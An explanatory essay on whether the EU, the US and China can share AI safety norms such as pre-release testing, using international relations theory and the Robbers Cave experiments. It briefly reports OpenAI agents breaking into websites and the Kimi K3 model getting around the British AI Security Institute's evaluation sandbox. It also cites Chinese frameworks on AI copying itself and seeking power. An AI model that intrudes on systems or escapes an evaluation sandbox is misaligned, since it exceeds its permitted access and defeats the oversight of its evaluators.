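# Shared AI safety norms among the EU, the US and China, and whether shared identity survives competition

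## What is an AI safety norm, and what do the EU, the US and China want from one?

An AI safety norm is a shared standard of conduct for those who build, sell or govern artificial intelligence, meant to prevent dangerous systems from doing serious harm. Examples include the expectations that a company will test a powerful model before releasing it and that a government will warn its neighbours when an AI system has run out of control on their networks. Governments have begun to bargain over such norms because the harm crosses borders. Washington and Beijing both worry about the hacking of infrastructure and AI help with bioweapons, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*, a report from the Asia-Pacific summit of November 2026. By then OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks online with little supervision, had broken into websites,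 including an Australian government portal.

Three powers matter most in this bargaining. The European Union has the most detailed AI law, and the US and China lead the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Each power and the partners that follow its lead on AI rules form a "bloc". The blocs compete with one another, and it is an open question whether they can hold the same standards for dangerous AI and whether any shared identity that grows with those standards would survive the competition.

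### Norms, laws, standards and values

The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink define a norm as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity" in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). A norm must be shared, meaning that the actors expect one another to follow it, but it need not appear in any statute.

One example of an AI safety norm is that developers should test a frontier model before release for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen or to break into a power grid. If developers share this norm, a company that skips the test will be expected to explain itself. It may deny skipping the test or argue that the new model was only a small update. Such excuses are good evidence that the norm exists, because a company would have little reason to excuse breaking a rule that nobody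 recognises.

A law differs from a norm in that a legislature passes it and usually attaches a penalty. Either can exist without the other, since a parliament may require a safety test and never enforce it, and developers may all run the test where no statute requires it. A technical standard specifies how to test: which tasks to set, how many attempts to allow, whether to switch off the model's safeguards first, and what score counts as dangerous. Two laboratories can accept the same norm but follow incompatible standards, so that a model passes in one and fails in the other. A private value is one developer's own conviction, such as a founder's belief that testing is right. It becomes part of a norm only when others expect testing of her and of each other.

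### Four levels of agreement

Summit statements tend to run together four things that can exist separately:

- Shared words. Governments use the same phrase, for instance that AI must be "safe". This costs almost nothing, and the phrase can cover opposite intentions.
- A shared rule. Governments give the same answer to who must do what, and when. For the test, that might mean that every developer above a stated size checks for help with bioweapons before release, and that a model which fails stays unreleased.
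- Shared practice kept at a cost. Behaviour follows the rule when following it hurts. An American company finds that its model fails, and holds it back for months while a Chinese competitor catches up.
- Shared identity. Rivals count each other as members of one group and give weight to each other's welfare. An American tester finds a flaw that would harm only the users of a Chinese model, and Washington tells Beijing about it and asks for nothing in return.

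A company that would have tested anyway, to protect its reputation, gives up nothing by testing, so its testing is weak evidence of what it would do under pressure.

Rivals also don't have to go through these in order. Two states can keep to a tacit practice for years with no agreed text, or sign a precise rule and break it within months. Shared identity is the hardest to observe, because a government that warns a rival about a flaw that threatens both of them may be acting only out of self-interest. To infer shared identity from conduct, we need cases that self-interest can't explain.

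### Why would rivals keep to a norm at all?

Realists answer that mostly they won't, or only while it suits the strong. Kenneth Waltz, in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), starts from the absence of any authority above states. Each state must see to its own survival, so it watches its power relative to the others, and an agreement that benefits both sides can still be a bad one for a state if its rival benefits more. For testing, a realist would ask how many months of lead the US and China would each lose. The side that loses more has a reason to refuse or cheat.

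Rational institutionalists accept that states are self-interested but think that cooperation fails more often because they lack information. Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984), the standard statement of this view, argues that states often pass up joint gains because each suspects that the other will cheat. Institutions help by making conduct visible and by ensuring that the parties will meet again, so that a reputation for cheating would hurt a state in later dealings. On this view, a testing norm needs auditors, published results and a channel for complaints, and it can last even if neither side comes to like the other more.

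Constructivism is the view that shared ideas and interaction form states' interests and identities, which can therefore change. Alexander Wendt, its best-known proponent, pointed out in *Constructing International Politics* (1995) that the US finds 500 British nuclear weapons less threatening than five North Korean ones. That difference comes from the history of the relationships, not the number of warheads. On this view, after years of joint testing, officials might come to see releasing an untested model as something a responsible power doesn't do, and stop weighing up each case. Governments can also come to see each other as enemies through the same process. Critics object that an analyst can fit a story about identity to nearly any outcome once it is known. This is a fair objection, and the theory is useful only where its prediction differs from those of the other two theories, chiefly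 when a norm has become burdensome to follow and a breach would probably go unnoticed.

### The European Union

The EU has turned the test into law through its AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689. The Act places duties on every provider of a general-purpose model, which is one that can do many kinds of task and that other firms build on. Under Article 53, providers must keep technical documentation, give information to those firms, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

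Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate these models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office (the Commission's AI regulator) and secure the models against intruders. Under Recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, providers should evaluate a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market".

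These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, with two more years for models already on sale, but the Commission could not punish breaches for the first twelve months. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall one. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are strong on paper, but whether they produce a practice that holds even when following it is a disadvantage depends on what the Commission does when a model that European businesses rely on fails an evaluation.

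The EU has delayed the Act's "high-risk" duties, which concern AI in uses such as hiring, credit and policing, and in products such as medical devices. The National Law Review, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), reported that an amending law in force since 27 July moves their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Xiaotong Sun, a legal researcher, allows in University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* that longer timelines may be a sensible response to bottlenecks, but warns that they may leave citizens less protected while AI spreads. The delay does not change the duty to test the largest models.

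### The United States

The US has no federal statute comparable to the AI Act. According to CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), California and New York have passed their own AI laws in the spirit of the earlier Biden policy, and this has put them in conflict with the federal government. (CERRE, the Centre on Regulation in Europe, is a think tank. Members including Amazon and Microsoft supported or advised the project.) The Trump administration's policy framework of March 2026 opposes creating a federal AI regulator and, as Sun notes in the University of Turku survey, aims for American "dominance".

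What the federal government has instead is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's preferred term for AI in general. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the wording at length. Each company undertakes to

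- "monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment", alignment being whether a model behaves as its makers intend, with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as named areas;
- give an internal team the job of checking that those controls work;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check them as well;
- put an independent committee of the board in charge of oversight.

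This falls just short of the testing norm. The quoted commitments set no score at which a company must hold a model back, and nobody can enforce them in court. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary. However, some of the steps now have deadlines. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that, after the meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies would form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and would have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The accord's text also allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

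Trump's position on international rules is much harder. In September he told the UN General Assembly that he rejected a "globalist scheme" to rein in AI (Revell, 2026, *Trump rebrands AI, rejects 'globalist scheme' to control tech*). Daily Sabah quotes him as telling the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation". In the same speech he called for care with the technology's "bad elements". So he objects to other people's authority over American AI rather than to every precaution. He has also accepted a two-way dialogue and an incident channel with China, according to the White House fact sheet described in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026).

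### China

China regulates AI one use at a time and has no general AI law, although a Foreign Ministry official told a UN meeting in August 2026 that research into broader legislation was speeding up, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The binding rules deal largely with content. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, services offered to the public must keep their output within the state's political limits, and those able to sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. Labelling measures in force since September 2025 require providers to put a visible label on AI-generated material and another in the file's metadata.

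China addresses catastrophic risk mainly in frameworks that guide developers but carry no penalties. The first AI safety framework under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, came out in September 2024. It did not rule out that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. According to The Straits Times, the September 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden "leap" in intelligence and a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control".

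China's policy on agents has gone further. In May 2026 the internet regulator and two other state bodies issued a policy that lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk. It requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper agent behaviour, and leaves the final decision with the user. Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, which draws on Reuters, notes that China relies on developers' duties, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing, and has not proposed independent monitors inside companies.

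Xi Jinping has made human control the centre of China's public message on AI. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, he said AI must be "always under human control" and called for laws, technical monitoring and emergency response. He repeated the theme at the White House in September, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), and in Shenzhen in November, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

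### What each hopes for and fears

The EU, the US and China now use overlapping language about testing but share only part of a rule. The EU has a legal duty backed by fines, the US has a promise by six companies, and China has assessments that grew out of content control, while its standards for loss of control are still being developed. They also mean partly different things by "safety". Brian Tse, who heads the research group Concordia AI, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" and differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised". CERRE similarly finds that the governments all pursue much the same goals, from preventing harm to innovation and national security, but rank them differently.

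With a common norm, European firms would not bear the cost of caution alone. Brussels already counts on foreign companies to adopt its rules in order to keep access to its market, and agreement with the US and China would make that less risky. CERRE advises the EU to build an alternative model with middle powers such as Canada and Japan rather than imitate the American or Chinese "digital empire". The EU fears falling behind. Much of its AI industry consists of small firms and start-ups, for which compliance is a heavy burden, and this pressure led the EU to delay the duties for high-risk systems.

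The American government has more to gain from a narrow norm than a general one. It would benefit if China kept its agents out of American networks and told Washington promptly when one escaped, and it could get both from a bilateral deal. Trump argued in September that efforts to constrain AI could let China overtake the US, and urged people not to "kill the Golden Goose", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Only control AI needs is high IQ President’*. This argument is almost purely realist. The companies that signed the accord also want the trust of customers and the public, as its text acknowledges.

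China wants a say in making the rules and continued access to the technology. In Shanghai, Xi backed a central role for the UN, announced a new AI organisation of 29 nations and praised open-source development. *China’s Xi calls for ‘secure, controllable’ AI as competition with US grows* (ul Khaliq, 2026) reports that he also warned against "overstretching" national security so that one country's safety comes before that of others. This warning fits China's long-standing complaint about American limits on chip exports, and Beijing would lose from a safety norm that was used to justify more of them. China also fears American models themselves. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in September that systems such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure.

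Xi's appeals may be partly strategic, as a sceptic in Washington could argue, because China trails the US and equal restraint would take away more of the US's advantage. But China's framework on loss of control dates from 2024, two years before the Shanghai speech, and its agent policy of May 2026 puts burdens on its own developers. Those developers have also given Beijing cause for worry at home. The Straits Times reported that in August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the sandbox (a sealed test environment) in which Britain's AI Security Institute was examining it.

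## How do norms spread between states, and how do they weaken?

The EU's law on testing frontier models, the American companies' promise and China's security assessments each grew out of domestic politics. For the three to become one norm, at least two of the powers would have to adopt a rule that began elsewhere. Political scientists have studied how this happens with women's suffrage, landmines and the laws of war, but they disagree about whether governments adopt norms because of persuasion, a desire for approval, imitation or pressure. The disagreement matters for the testing norm because a government that gives in to pressure tends to adopt a weaker rule than one that has been persuaded.

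### The life cycle of a norm

Finnemore and Sikkink's article defining norms also describes their "life cycle". A norm emerges, cascades to other states once enough have accepted it, and then becomes so familiar that nobody argues about it.

Norms start to spread when people or organisations, called norm entrepreneurs, work to persuade others to adopt them. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who was at the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped found what became the Red Cross and promoted the first Geneva Convention. He and his colleagues had to convince commanders to stop treating captured medical staff and supplies as spoils of war. Persuasion depends largely on the choice of words. Campaigners against "female circumcision" won little support, because many societies value male circumcision. They won far more when they called the practice mutilation and a form of violence against women. Advocates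 of testing AI models can liken the test to a drug trial, which most people already accept, but Trump has called international AI rules of any kind "globalist".

Norm entrepreneurs also need governments to take up their cause, and usually a set of written rules that settle what counts as a breach. Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively put the tipping point at about a third of all states. Twenty states had given women the vote by 1930, more than eighty years after the Seneca Falls Conference, an early women's rights meeting in the US. Some 48 more did so in the next twenty years. About 60 states supported a ban on anti-personnel landmines in May 1997, and by the end of that year more than 120 had signed the Ottawa treaty banning them. Finnemore and Sikkink admit that nobody has a theory of why norms tip where they do. Two successes also can't establish a threshold, since scholars are less likely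 to study a campaign that stalled at, say, 40% of states.

After the tipping point, governments adopt a norm for different reasons than earlier adopters did. Before 1930 no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home, but later adopters often faced no such pressure. Finnemore and Sikkink think that these governments wanted to look legitimate, including to their own citizens, who judge them partly by comparison with other countries. Governments also want to belong, and their leaders want to think well of themselves. States that already hold the norm play on these motives with praise, criticism and sometimes sanctions. One sign of a cascade in AI would be a government making testing compulsory when no group at home had asked for it.

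A norm is fully internalised when hardly anyone debates it, as with the immunity of medical staff in war. Professional training contributes much to internalisation because it teaches people what to value as well as how to do the job. Engineers trained to test routinely for dangerous capabilities would probably keep doing so with little supervision, and epistemic communities, the expert networks that advise governments, could spread the practice to other countries.

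Many norms never reach a tipping point. The temperance movement's didn't, although the movement shared many organisers with the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage. Finnemore and Sikkink report one explanation from Sikkink's work with Margaret Keck, that norms spread best when they promote legal equality or protect vulnerable people from bodily harm, especially if the chain from cause to victim is short. The chain from a skipped safety test to a victim is long, and nobody can identify the victim until something goes wrong. This makes the testing norm harder to spread, although a serious accident would shorten the chain.

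### Critical states

Finnemore and Sikkink call a state "critical" if a norm can't achieve its purpose without it. France and Britain were critical to the landmine ban because they produced landmines, and their decision to join in mid-1997 may well have helped to set off the cascade. A country that neither made nor used landmines could join without changing anything it did. Moral standing can also make a state critical, as it did for South Africa under Nelson Mandela. But a norm can cascade without the support of every critical state, as the landmine ban did despite the US refusal to support the Ottawa treaty.

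Counting the states that adopt a norm is a better guide for landmines than for AI. Each country that stops laying mines prevents injuries, whether or not the US does the same. An untested AI model can do harm in every country it reaches. Suppose the 27 EU states and 38 other countries with no frontier developer of their own made testing compulsory. They would make up just over a third of the UN's 193 members, so on a simple count the norm would have reached its tipping point. But American and Chinese companies build the most capable models, and they could keep releasing them untested unless they chose to follow the new rules in order to sell in those 65 countries.

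If the US joined and China stayed out, fewer untested models would be released, which would help. But a Chinese model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would be as dangerous as before, and American companies would always have an argument for leaving. The same would be true if China joined and the US stayed out. Both countries are critical to preventing catastrophic harm, so a cascade that lacked either one would not achieve that aim, however many other governments signed.

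### How officials come round

The life cycle gives reasons why a reluctant government might join, but it leaves out most of what happens inside it. Alastair Iain Johnston, in *Social States* (2008), tried to fill this gap by looking for evidence of mimicking, social influence and persuasion in China's entry into arms-control and security bodies between 1980 and 2000. He chose China because it looked like a hard case: it had a strong tradition of power politics, could expect to become a great power, and by his reckoning gained no relative power from joining. Johnston drew on more than 120 interviews with Chinese officials and with North American, Japanese and Singaporean practitioners, according to a review by David Ambrosetti (2010), also titled *Social States*.

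A cautious newcomer mimics other members before it knows the rules. When China entered the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, around 1980, its foreign ministry copied how other members organised their arms-control work. Chinese delegates learned to write working papers and make technical arguments instead of speeches. As the negotiations grew faster and more complex, the ministry's new specialists took the lead in coordinating policy, despite rivalry with the army and the nuclear weapons establishment. The specialists then had a professional stake in China staying a member.

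Social influence works through a state's concern for its standing. In 1996 China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and accepted stricter rules on the design of landmines. Both went against the interests of the Chinese army, which wanted to finish its nuclear testing programme and made money from selling mines. China's diplomats still looked for compromises because they wanted China to be seen as a responsible great power. Criticism of China's nuclear tests of 1993 to 1996 was especially influential when it came from non-Western countries.

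Persuasion goes further because it changes what officials believe works or is right. Johnston found it among Chinese officials in the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security dialogue run by the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. He argues that they became convinced that states in the region could do better by working together than by each looking after itself.

Ambrosetti also discusses two failures to persuade China, which would not sign the Ottawa treaty on landmines and did not yield to foreign appeals over human rights. He suggests that the landmine campaign had little influence on Beijing because it bypassed the usual negotiations between governments and relied on loud public pressure from non-governmental organisations. If that is right, open letters and protests would do less to persuade China on AI testing than criticism from developing countries in a forum that Beijing accepts.

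Johnston's case for persuasion is the weakest of his three. Ambrosetti objects that official statements and media coverage can't establish a real change of mind, and that Johnston struggles to rule out the realist explanation that Beijing wanted a counterweight to American pressure. He also doubts that reputation and material power are as separate as Johnston makes them, since officials can use a good reputation abroad to win resources at home. Olson (2012), in *Challenging the Predominant Modes of Thought*, notes that the interviews were all anonymous and date from 1996 to 2001, so they offer little evidence about Chinese thinking since then. He adds that Johnston ignores how China changed the other participants. *Pathways to Socialisation*, a study of China and Russia in peace operations and development aid, treats socialisation as competitive because a rising power promotes its own norms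 as well as learning those of others. AI norms could also spread in both directions, with Washington adopting Xi's phrase about human control of AI and Beijing adopting testing.

Jeffrey Checkel's *International Institutions and Socialization in Europe* (2005) draws on research on European institutions to distinguish strategic calculation, role playing and normative suasion. Strategic calculation covers the rewards and punishments to which Johnston gives the least weight. In role playing, an official does what her position calls for, whether or not she agrees with it. In normative suasion, which is close to Johnston's persuasion, argument has changed what the official wants. Checkel's earlier article *Why Comply?* treats the rationalist and constructivist explanations of compliance as each partly right and tries to connect them.

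These distinctions matter most when circumstances change, and outsiders would find them hard to see before then. A ministry that requires safety tests to get imported chips will probably drop the tests if the imports stop. Officials who see testing as part of a regulator's role will keep it up until a new minister redefines the role. Officials who are convinced by the arguments for testing may defend it even against that minister.

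### What happens to the testing norm on the way

*The International Diffusion of Liberalism* (Beth Simmons, Frank Dobbin and Geoffrey Garrett, 2006) identifies four ways policies spread between countries: coercion, competition, learning and emulation. Each would produce a different version of the testing norm.

In coercion, a stronger party changes a weaker party's incentives to adopt a policy. The US might allow chip sales only to Chinese companies that test their models. China would then have a reason to test only as much as the licence required and to keep the results vague, and it might suspect that questions about capabilities were meant to gather intelligence for the US.

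When governments compete, they adjust their rules to attract or keep business. If the US dropped its tests, the EU might shorten its own so that European companies could release models as early as American ones. Competition can also raise standards, for instance if hospitals and banks prefer certified models. But those customers would pay for proof that a model is reliable, and would care less whether it could help someone else make a pathogen.

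Norms can spread through learning, when a government revises its beliefs in light of evidence. For example, after Kimi K3 got around its British sandbox, a Chinese regulator might conclude that its own test environments were also too weak. It could then borrow a method along with the reasons for it, so learning is the route most likely to preserve the norm's content. However, governments seldom publish the failures that others could learn most from.

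Emulation is copying others in order to resemble them. For example, a government might open an AI safety institute because countries it admires have them, and the institute might have a director but no access to any company's models. It might become effective later, as China's disarmament specialists did.

Local officials and experts also reshape a foreign norm to fit what they already believe, a process that Amitav Acharya called localisation in *How Ideas Spread* (2004). He found that Southeast Asian governments accepted cooperative security, the European idea that rivals can reduce danger through regular dialogue, after removing the parts that clashed with their habits of informality and non-interference. This led to the ASEAN Regional Forum. They rejected humanitarian intervention, also an idea from outside the region, because they could not reconcile it with non-interference. Asian governments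 had therefore already adapted the forum to suit themselves when, as Johnston believes, China was open to persuasion there.

Acharya expects a norm to do best where local advocates can attach it to an institution that would gain standing from it. The EU's testing duty is attached to product law, which is why it applies when a provider puts a model on the market. In the US the natural place for the norm is corporate governance, and the September accord relies on auditors and board committees. In China it is the security assessment. Officials could easily add a check for help with bioweapons, but they could also describe the existing political check as safety testing. A European negotiator who heard that China assesses models before release might think China had adopted the norm when it had only a similar procedure.

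### How norms weaken

A norm can still weaken after states adopt it. Antje Wiener observes in *A Theory of Contestation* (2014) that people interpret a norm through the experience of their own country and profession, so officials can clash over how to apply a text that everyone has signed. She doesn't consider such conflict harmful in itself, because governments are more likely to regard a norm as legitimate if they have had a chance to dispute its meaning. This is an argument for letting China and the US help write the testing rule instead of presenting them with a European one.

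Resistance can also be organised. Alan Bloomfield (2016), in *Norm Antipreneurs and Theorising Resistance to Normative Change*, coined the word "antipreneur" for an actor who defends the existing order against a new norm. Antipreneurs have the easier task because reformers must prove that a change is needed, and because many international bodies decide by consensus, which lets one determined government block it. An opponent of international AI testing has only to defend the old and widely accepted principle that each state governs its own companies. Trump fits Bloomfield's definition on international rules, though not on testing itself, given the September accord. Beijing could invoke the same principle against foreign inspectors.

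In *Things We Lost in the Fire* (2020), Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann expect that arguments about how a norm applies will clarify it and often strengthen it, while widespread arguments about its validity will weaken it. A company that asks whether a small update counts as a new model is arguing about how the duty to test applies and takes the duty itself for granted. A government that calls testing a plot to slow its industry down is denying that the duty exists.

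*Norms under Challenge* (2019) judges a norm's robustness by whether states endorse it, write it into domestic rules and comply with it, and by how third parties react to a breach. Third-party reactions are easy to overlook. If a Chinese laboratory skipped a safety test the norm required, and China joined the US and the EU in objecting, the norm might become stronger. If none of the three objected, the norm would be at risk even if most other laboratories still complied.

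A norm can still lose its effect through long disputes over how it applies. If developers class every release as a small update that needs no testing, nobody tests, even though nobody has rejected the duty to test. *A Fox in the Henhouse* (Dukalskis, 2022), a study of China at the UN Human Rights Council, describes how authoritarian governments pretend to comply with human rights norms while deflecting their substance. They can also work inside existing institutions to change what the norms contain. Democratic governments and private companies can do the same. Their statements alone won't reveal this, so the only reliable evidence is whether they keep following a norm when it puts them at a disadvantage.

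### What each account predicts

The table applies these accounts to the testing norm, with a last row for the view that interests explain everything.

| Account | EU | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life cycle (Finnemore and Sikkink) | Presses others to adopt the test and criticises refusals | Brings many followers if it joins | Brings many followers if it joins |
| Social influence (Johnston) | Gives ground when close partners object | Gives ground when allies object | Gives ground when developing countries object |
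| Persuasion (Johnston, Checkel) | Officials defend the test against their own industry | The test outlasts a change of president | Security officials argue for the test, as well as diplomats |
| Localisation (Acharya) | Test as product law | Test as company audit | Test as part of security assessment |
| Contestation (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann) | Argues about which models the rule covers | Weakens the norm if it denies any duty to test | Weakens the norm if it denies any duty to test |
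| Interests alone | Trims the test if rivals don't follow | Drops the test when its lead shrinks | Loses interest in restraint once it catches up |

Interests can explain much of what the other rows predict. A government may concede to its critics because it fears losing trade, and an audit may survive a change of president because insurers demand it. The evidence for this view is strong even in Europe, where one would expect persuasion to be effective. Schimmelfennig (2005), in *Strategic Calculation and International Socialization*, examined the Central and Eastern European countries that had violated liberal norms and concluded that they would not have complied over time unless EU and NATO membership had depended on it. None of the three powers can offer another a reward as large as membership.

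Finnemore and Sikkink argue that following a norm is often in a state's interest, and that norm entrepreneurs calculate carefully to change what other people want. It is therefore useful to ask where an interest came from. This is reasonable, but it makes their account harder to refute, because almost any motive can then count as the product of an earlier norm.

Timing can help separate the two explanations, because China gives up less by holding back while it trails the US. If Chinese companies caught up and Beijing then let its testing rules lapse, interests would be the better explanation. If Beijing instead held back a leading Chinese model that had failed a test, with no reward on offer and an American rival about to launch, the decision would be hard to explain by interests.

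## When do rivals come to see themselves as one group?

If Beijing did hold back a leading model with nothing to gain, one explanation would be that Chinese officials had come to see harm to Americans and Europeans as partly their own loss. That would be shared identity, and Alexander Wendt gave the best-known account of how it might arise between states. In *Collective Identity Formation and the International State* (1994), he objected that realists and institutionalists both assume states are egoists and ask only how to get them to cooperate. His book *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999) sets out when he expects states to stop being egoists towards one another.

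### Enemies, rivals and friends

Wendt agrees with realists that no authority stands above states, but he denies that this alone makes them hostile. Much depends on whether each state sees the other as an enemy, a rival or a friend. Enemies do not recognise each other's right to exist, so each prepares for the worst. Rivals accept each other's sovereignty but expect that the other may sometimes use force in a dispute. Friends follow two rules: they settle their disputes without war or the threat of war, and they fight together if a third party threatens one of them. Allies may behave this way for a time, but they expect the arrangement to end and plan for it.

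Friendship in this sense covers only national security, so friendly states can quarrel bitterly over trade or AI rules as long as neither threatens force.

A state may act as an enemy, rival or friend because a stronger state compels it, because it benefits from the role, or because it accepts the role as right. Wendt compares self-interested friendship to a hat that a state puts on each morning and takes off once the disadvantages outweigh the benefits. Shared identity requires the state to accept the role as right.

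### Wendt's four variables

Wendt lists three active causes of shared identity (interdependence, common fate and homogeneity) and one condition that allows them to work, which is self-restraint.

Two states are interdependent when the outcome for each depends on the other's choices. Wendt borrows a distinction between sensitivity, how strongly a change in one state affects the other, and vulnerability, what a state would lose by ending the relationship. If either is very one-sided, the relationship is closer to dependence. Interdependence gives selfish states a reason to cooperate. When they cooperate, each treats the other as a partner. If this goes on long enough, each starts to think of itself as a partner too. Talking speeds this up, because officials can describe a problem as "ours" before anyone has acted on it.

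States share a common fate when the welfare of each depends on what happens to the group as a whole, usually because something outside the group threatens it. Wendt's examples include Nazi Germany and the thinning of the ozone layer. With AI, common fate is easy to confuse with interdependence. If a Chinese company releases a dangerous model, it harms Americans through a choice made in China, which is interdependence. An uncontrolled AI agent spreading through both countries' networks is a common threat. The same incident can look like either, and a government that can trace the agent to its rival will probably see an injury by that rival rather than a shared danger.

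Homogeneity means states are alike in their institutions, especially in how they govern themselves. This likeness can reduce conflicts and help people see foreigners as similar to themselves, but Wendt considers it a weak source of shared identity on its own. European monarchies resembled one another closely and fought for centuries, and Arab states have shown little unity despite a common language and religion. Groups that grow more alike may even exaggerate small differences to stay distinct.

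### Why self-restraint is required

All three active causes make it more attractive to identify with another state, but none makes it safe. A state that gives weight to a rival's needs may neglect its own, and the rival may take advantage. Interdependence can make states more afraid of this because it gives each side more ways to hurt the other. Wendt therefore thinks that shared identity requires each state to believe that the other will limit its demands even when nothing forces it to. His example is the Bahamas, whose officials could not stop a US invasion but don't worry about one because they know that the US will restrain itself.

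To form a shared identity, rivals need both restraint and a reason to care about each other, since two states that leave each other in peace may simply be indifferent. Any one of the three active causes can supply that reason, and shared identity is more likely when more of them are present. A strong external constraint, such as the certainty of nuclear retaliation, can substitute for restraint for a while, but each side must then keep worrying that the other will find a way around it.

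States can learn that a rival is restrained by watching it follow rules for years without complaint, or by observing how it governs itself, since democracies rarely fight one another. A quicker method is self-binding, in which a state makes a visible sacrifice without demanding anything in return. The Soviet Union did this by withdrawing from Afghanistan and Eastern Europe, and postwar Germany and Japan did it through constitutional limits on the use of force abroad. Wendt also cites Ukraine's surrender of its nuclear weapons, but Russia, which promised in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders, seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. Wendt did warn that self-binding makes sense only for a state that doesn't expect to suffer badly from it. An American government that held back an AI model to reassure China would need to be confident that China wouldn't use the delay to take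 the lead.

The argument is circular, because cooperation is supposed to create shared identity but is also a sign of it. Wendt accepts this but thinks it harmless, since states can start cooperating for selfish reasons. But it means we can't use friendly speeches to measure his variables. A president who says that all nations face the same danger from AI may already be expressing a shared identity, or may just be polite. Trade, weapons, institutions and exposure to the danger are better evidence, because they exist whatever leaders say.

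### Security communities

Wendt built on older research into how countries stop preparing for war against each other. *Political Community and the North Atlantic Area* (1957), by Karl Deutsch and colleagues, defined a security community by the "real assurance that the members of that community will not fight each other physically". Some of these communities merge under one government, as the American states did. In others, called "pluralistic", the members stay independent. The US and Canada, for example, argue over fishing and trade, and the US is far stronger, but neither considers using its army against the other.

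Deutsch and his colleagues compared historical cases around the North Atlantic, including unions that broke up, and found that pluralistic communities had kept the peace better than merged ones. Pluralistic communities also seemed to require less of their members, who had to hold compatible values on the matters that divided them politically, respond quickly to each other's needs, and be able to predict each other's behaviour. Extensive communication between the two populations helped them meet all three requirements.

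Emanuel Adler and Michael Barnett revived the idea in *Security Communities* (1998) and described how such a community forms in stages. First, something such as a new technology, an economic change or an outside threat gives states a reason to coordinate. Regular dealings and joint organisations then let officials learn from one another, and powerful states can draw others in. This builds trust and a shared identity, which reinforce each other until the members expect all change between them to be peaceful. An agreement to report AI accidents would belong at the beginning of that process. It would give states a reason to keep meeting, but most pairs of states that meet regularly never become a security community.

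### The experiments underneath

Theories of shared identity between states borrow heavily from social psychology, particularly from a 1954 experiment at a summer camp in Robbers Cave State Park, Oklahoma. Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues took 22 boys aged about eleven, who didn't know each other, and let them form two groups, the Rattlers and the Eagles. They set the groups against each other in a tournament with prizes only for the winners. The boys traded insults, raided each other's cabins and soon wanted nothing to do with the other side.

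Sherif's *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict* (1958) describes how the staff tried to reconcile the two groups of boys. Shared meals and films failed because the boys kept abusing each other at them. The staff then arranged problems that neither group could solve alone, which Sherif called superordinate goals. The boys had to deal with a water shortage, pool their resources to get a film they wanted, and restart the vehicle that carried their food. Hostility fell as these tasks accumulated. The share of friends chosen from the other group rose from almost none to 23% in one group and 36% in the other. The share of the harshest judgements, such as that all of the others were "stinkers", fell from 21% to 1.5% in one group and from 36.5% to 6% in the other.

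The staff did far more than observe, so this is weaker support for common fate and interdependence as causes of shared identity than it appears. Perry (2014), in *The view from the boys*, interviewed participants and former staff and found that the researchers had picked athletic boys because they expected them to be competitive, manipulated the scores to keep the rivalry close, and let the Eagles win for fear that they would go home. She also recalls Michael Billig's observation that the camp contained a third group, the experimenters, who held all the power. A review in Australian Book Review of Perry's later book reports her view that Sherif was trying to confirm his hypotheses rather than test them.

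The camp that Sherif ran a year earlier, in 1953, may be more informative. All the boys spent time together before staff divided them into teams, and competition then failed to make them hostile. When one team congratulated its opponents on their sportsmanship, a member of staff called the boys "soft". Staff also pulled down a tent in the hope that one side would blame the other. Sherif eventually wrote the study off as a failure, but Platow and Hunter (2014) argue in *Necessarily collectivistic* that the boys already had a shared sense of "us", which kept the later competition friendly. They note that a 1983 study by Andrew Tyerman and Christopher Spencer found the same. If they are right, rivals who form a common group before they compete should quarrel less than rivals who, like the US and China, try to form one afterwards.

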